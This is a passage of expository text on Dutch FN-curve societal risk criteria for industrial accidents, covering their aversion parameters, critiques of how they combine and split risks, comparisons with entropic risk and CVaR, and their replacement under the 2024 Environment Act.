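TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives the Dutch values for industrial sites as C = 10⁻³ and α = 2. With these values, accidents that kill at least 10 people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and those that kill at least 100 no more than once in 10 million. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer. With α = 1, it would only have to be ten times rarer, which the textbook calls risk neutral. The usual justification for a steeper line is that losing 1,000 people in one explosion is worse for a society than losing them one at a time in traffic.

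The Dutch line increases an accident's weight by the same factor for every tenfold increase in deaths, which an exponential can't do. If θ is about 0.39 per death, one accident with 10 deaths counts as much as 100 accidents with one death each, but one with 100 deaths counts as much as about 10¹⁵ accidents with 10. An evaluator who measures harm in deaths would do better with a power function, or with explicit weights for each range of deaths.

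Dutch policy wasn't consistent about large accidents. Jongejan notes that cost-benefit studies of flood defences valued every death equally, while the industrial criterion gave extra weight to accidents with many deaths. Another proposal for national limits, also described by TU Delft, adds three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths per year. Like the mean plus variance, it can rank a disaster that is sure to happen as safer than the same disaster with a 50% chance of happening.

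Critics of the lines objected mainly to how they combine risks. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) explains that the result for a system depends only on the point where its curve comes closest to the limit or exceeds it by the largest factor. In the paper's example, one system kills 10 people once every 10 years and another kills 100 people once every 100 years. With the limit F(n) ≤ 1/n, each is exactly at the boundary. Together they should be exactly at the boundary of a limit twice as high, 2/n, but they reach only 55% of it, so combining two barely tolerable systems makes them appear comfortably safe.

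Jongejan's thesis has a similar example in which a hazardous site has a 1% yearly probability of killing 10 people and a 0.01% yearly probability of killing 100. Suppose a decision-maker measures disutility by the square of the number of deaths and finds this risk just acceptable. If engineers eliminate the larger accident, the decision-maker should accept a 2% probability of the smaller one. A line drawn through the original risks would allow only 1.01%.

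Where a system's boundaries are drawn can also change whether it passes. Splitting a large plant into smaller legal entities, each with its own limit, could bring it within the criterion. The Dutch limit for transporting dangerous goods applied to each kilometre of road. A 25-kilometre route that just met the limit on every kilometre would pass, while a route with one kilometre at five times the limit and very little risk elsewhere would fail, even though the second route was safer overall. An AI developer could exploit a similar rule by dividing one product into several, each with its own allowance for harm.

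Entropic risk avoids the inconsistency that Evans and Verlander found. If two categories of input have the same entropic risk, so does any mixture of them. CVaR doesn't have this property, as the earlier mixture of two models with a CVaR of 1.9 showed. But a limit on the total harm of each product would still give a developer a reason to split products, whichever summary it used.

In the Netherlands, the curve was a reference value that local authorities had to consider, never a hard legal limit. It lost its central place after an evaluation of the policy, reported in Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), concluded that the concepts and the curve didn't fit the way administrators and citizens perceived risk. The Environment Act took effect in January 2024, according to Boeve and Groothuijse's *Kroniek van het omgevingsrecht* (2024). It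 instead uses "attention areas", zones around a hazardous activity where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Authorities must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, but the law no longer requires them to calculate the curve, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020).
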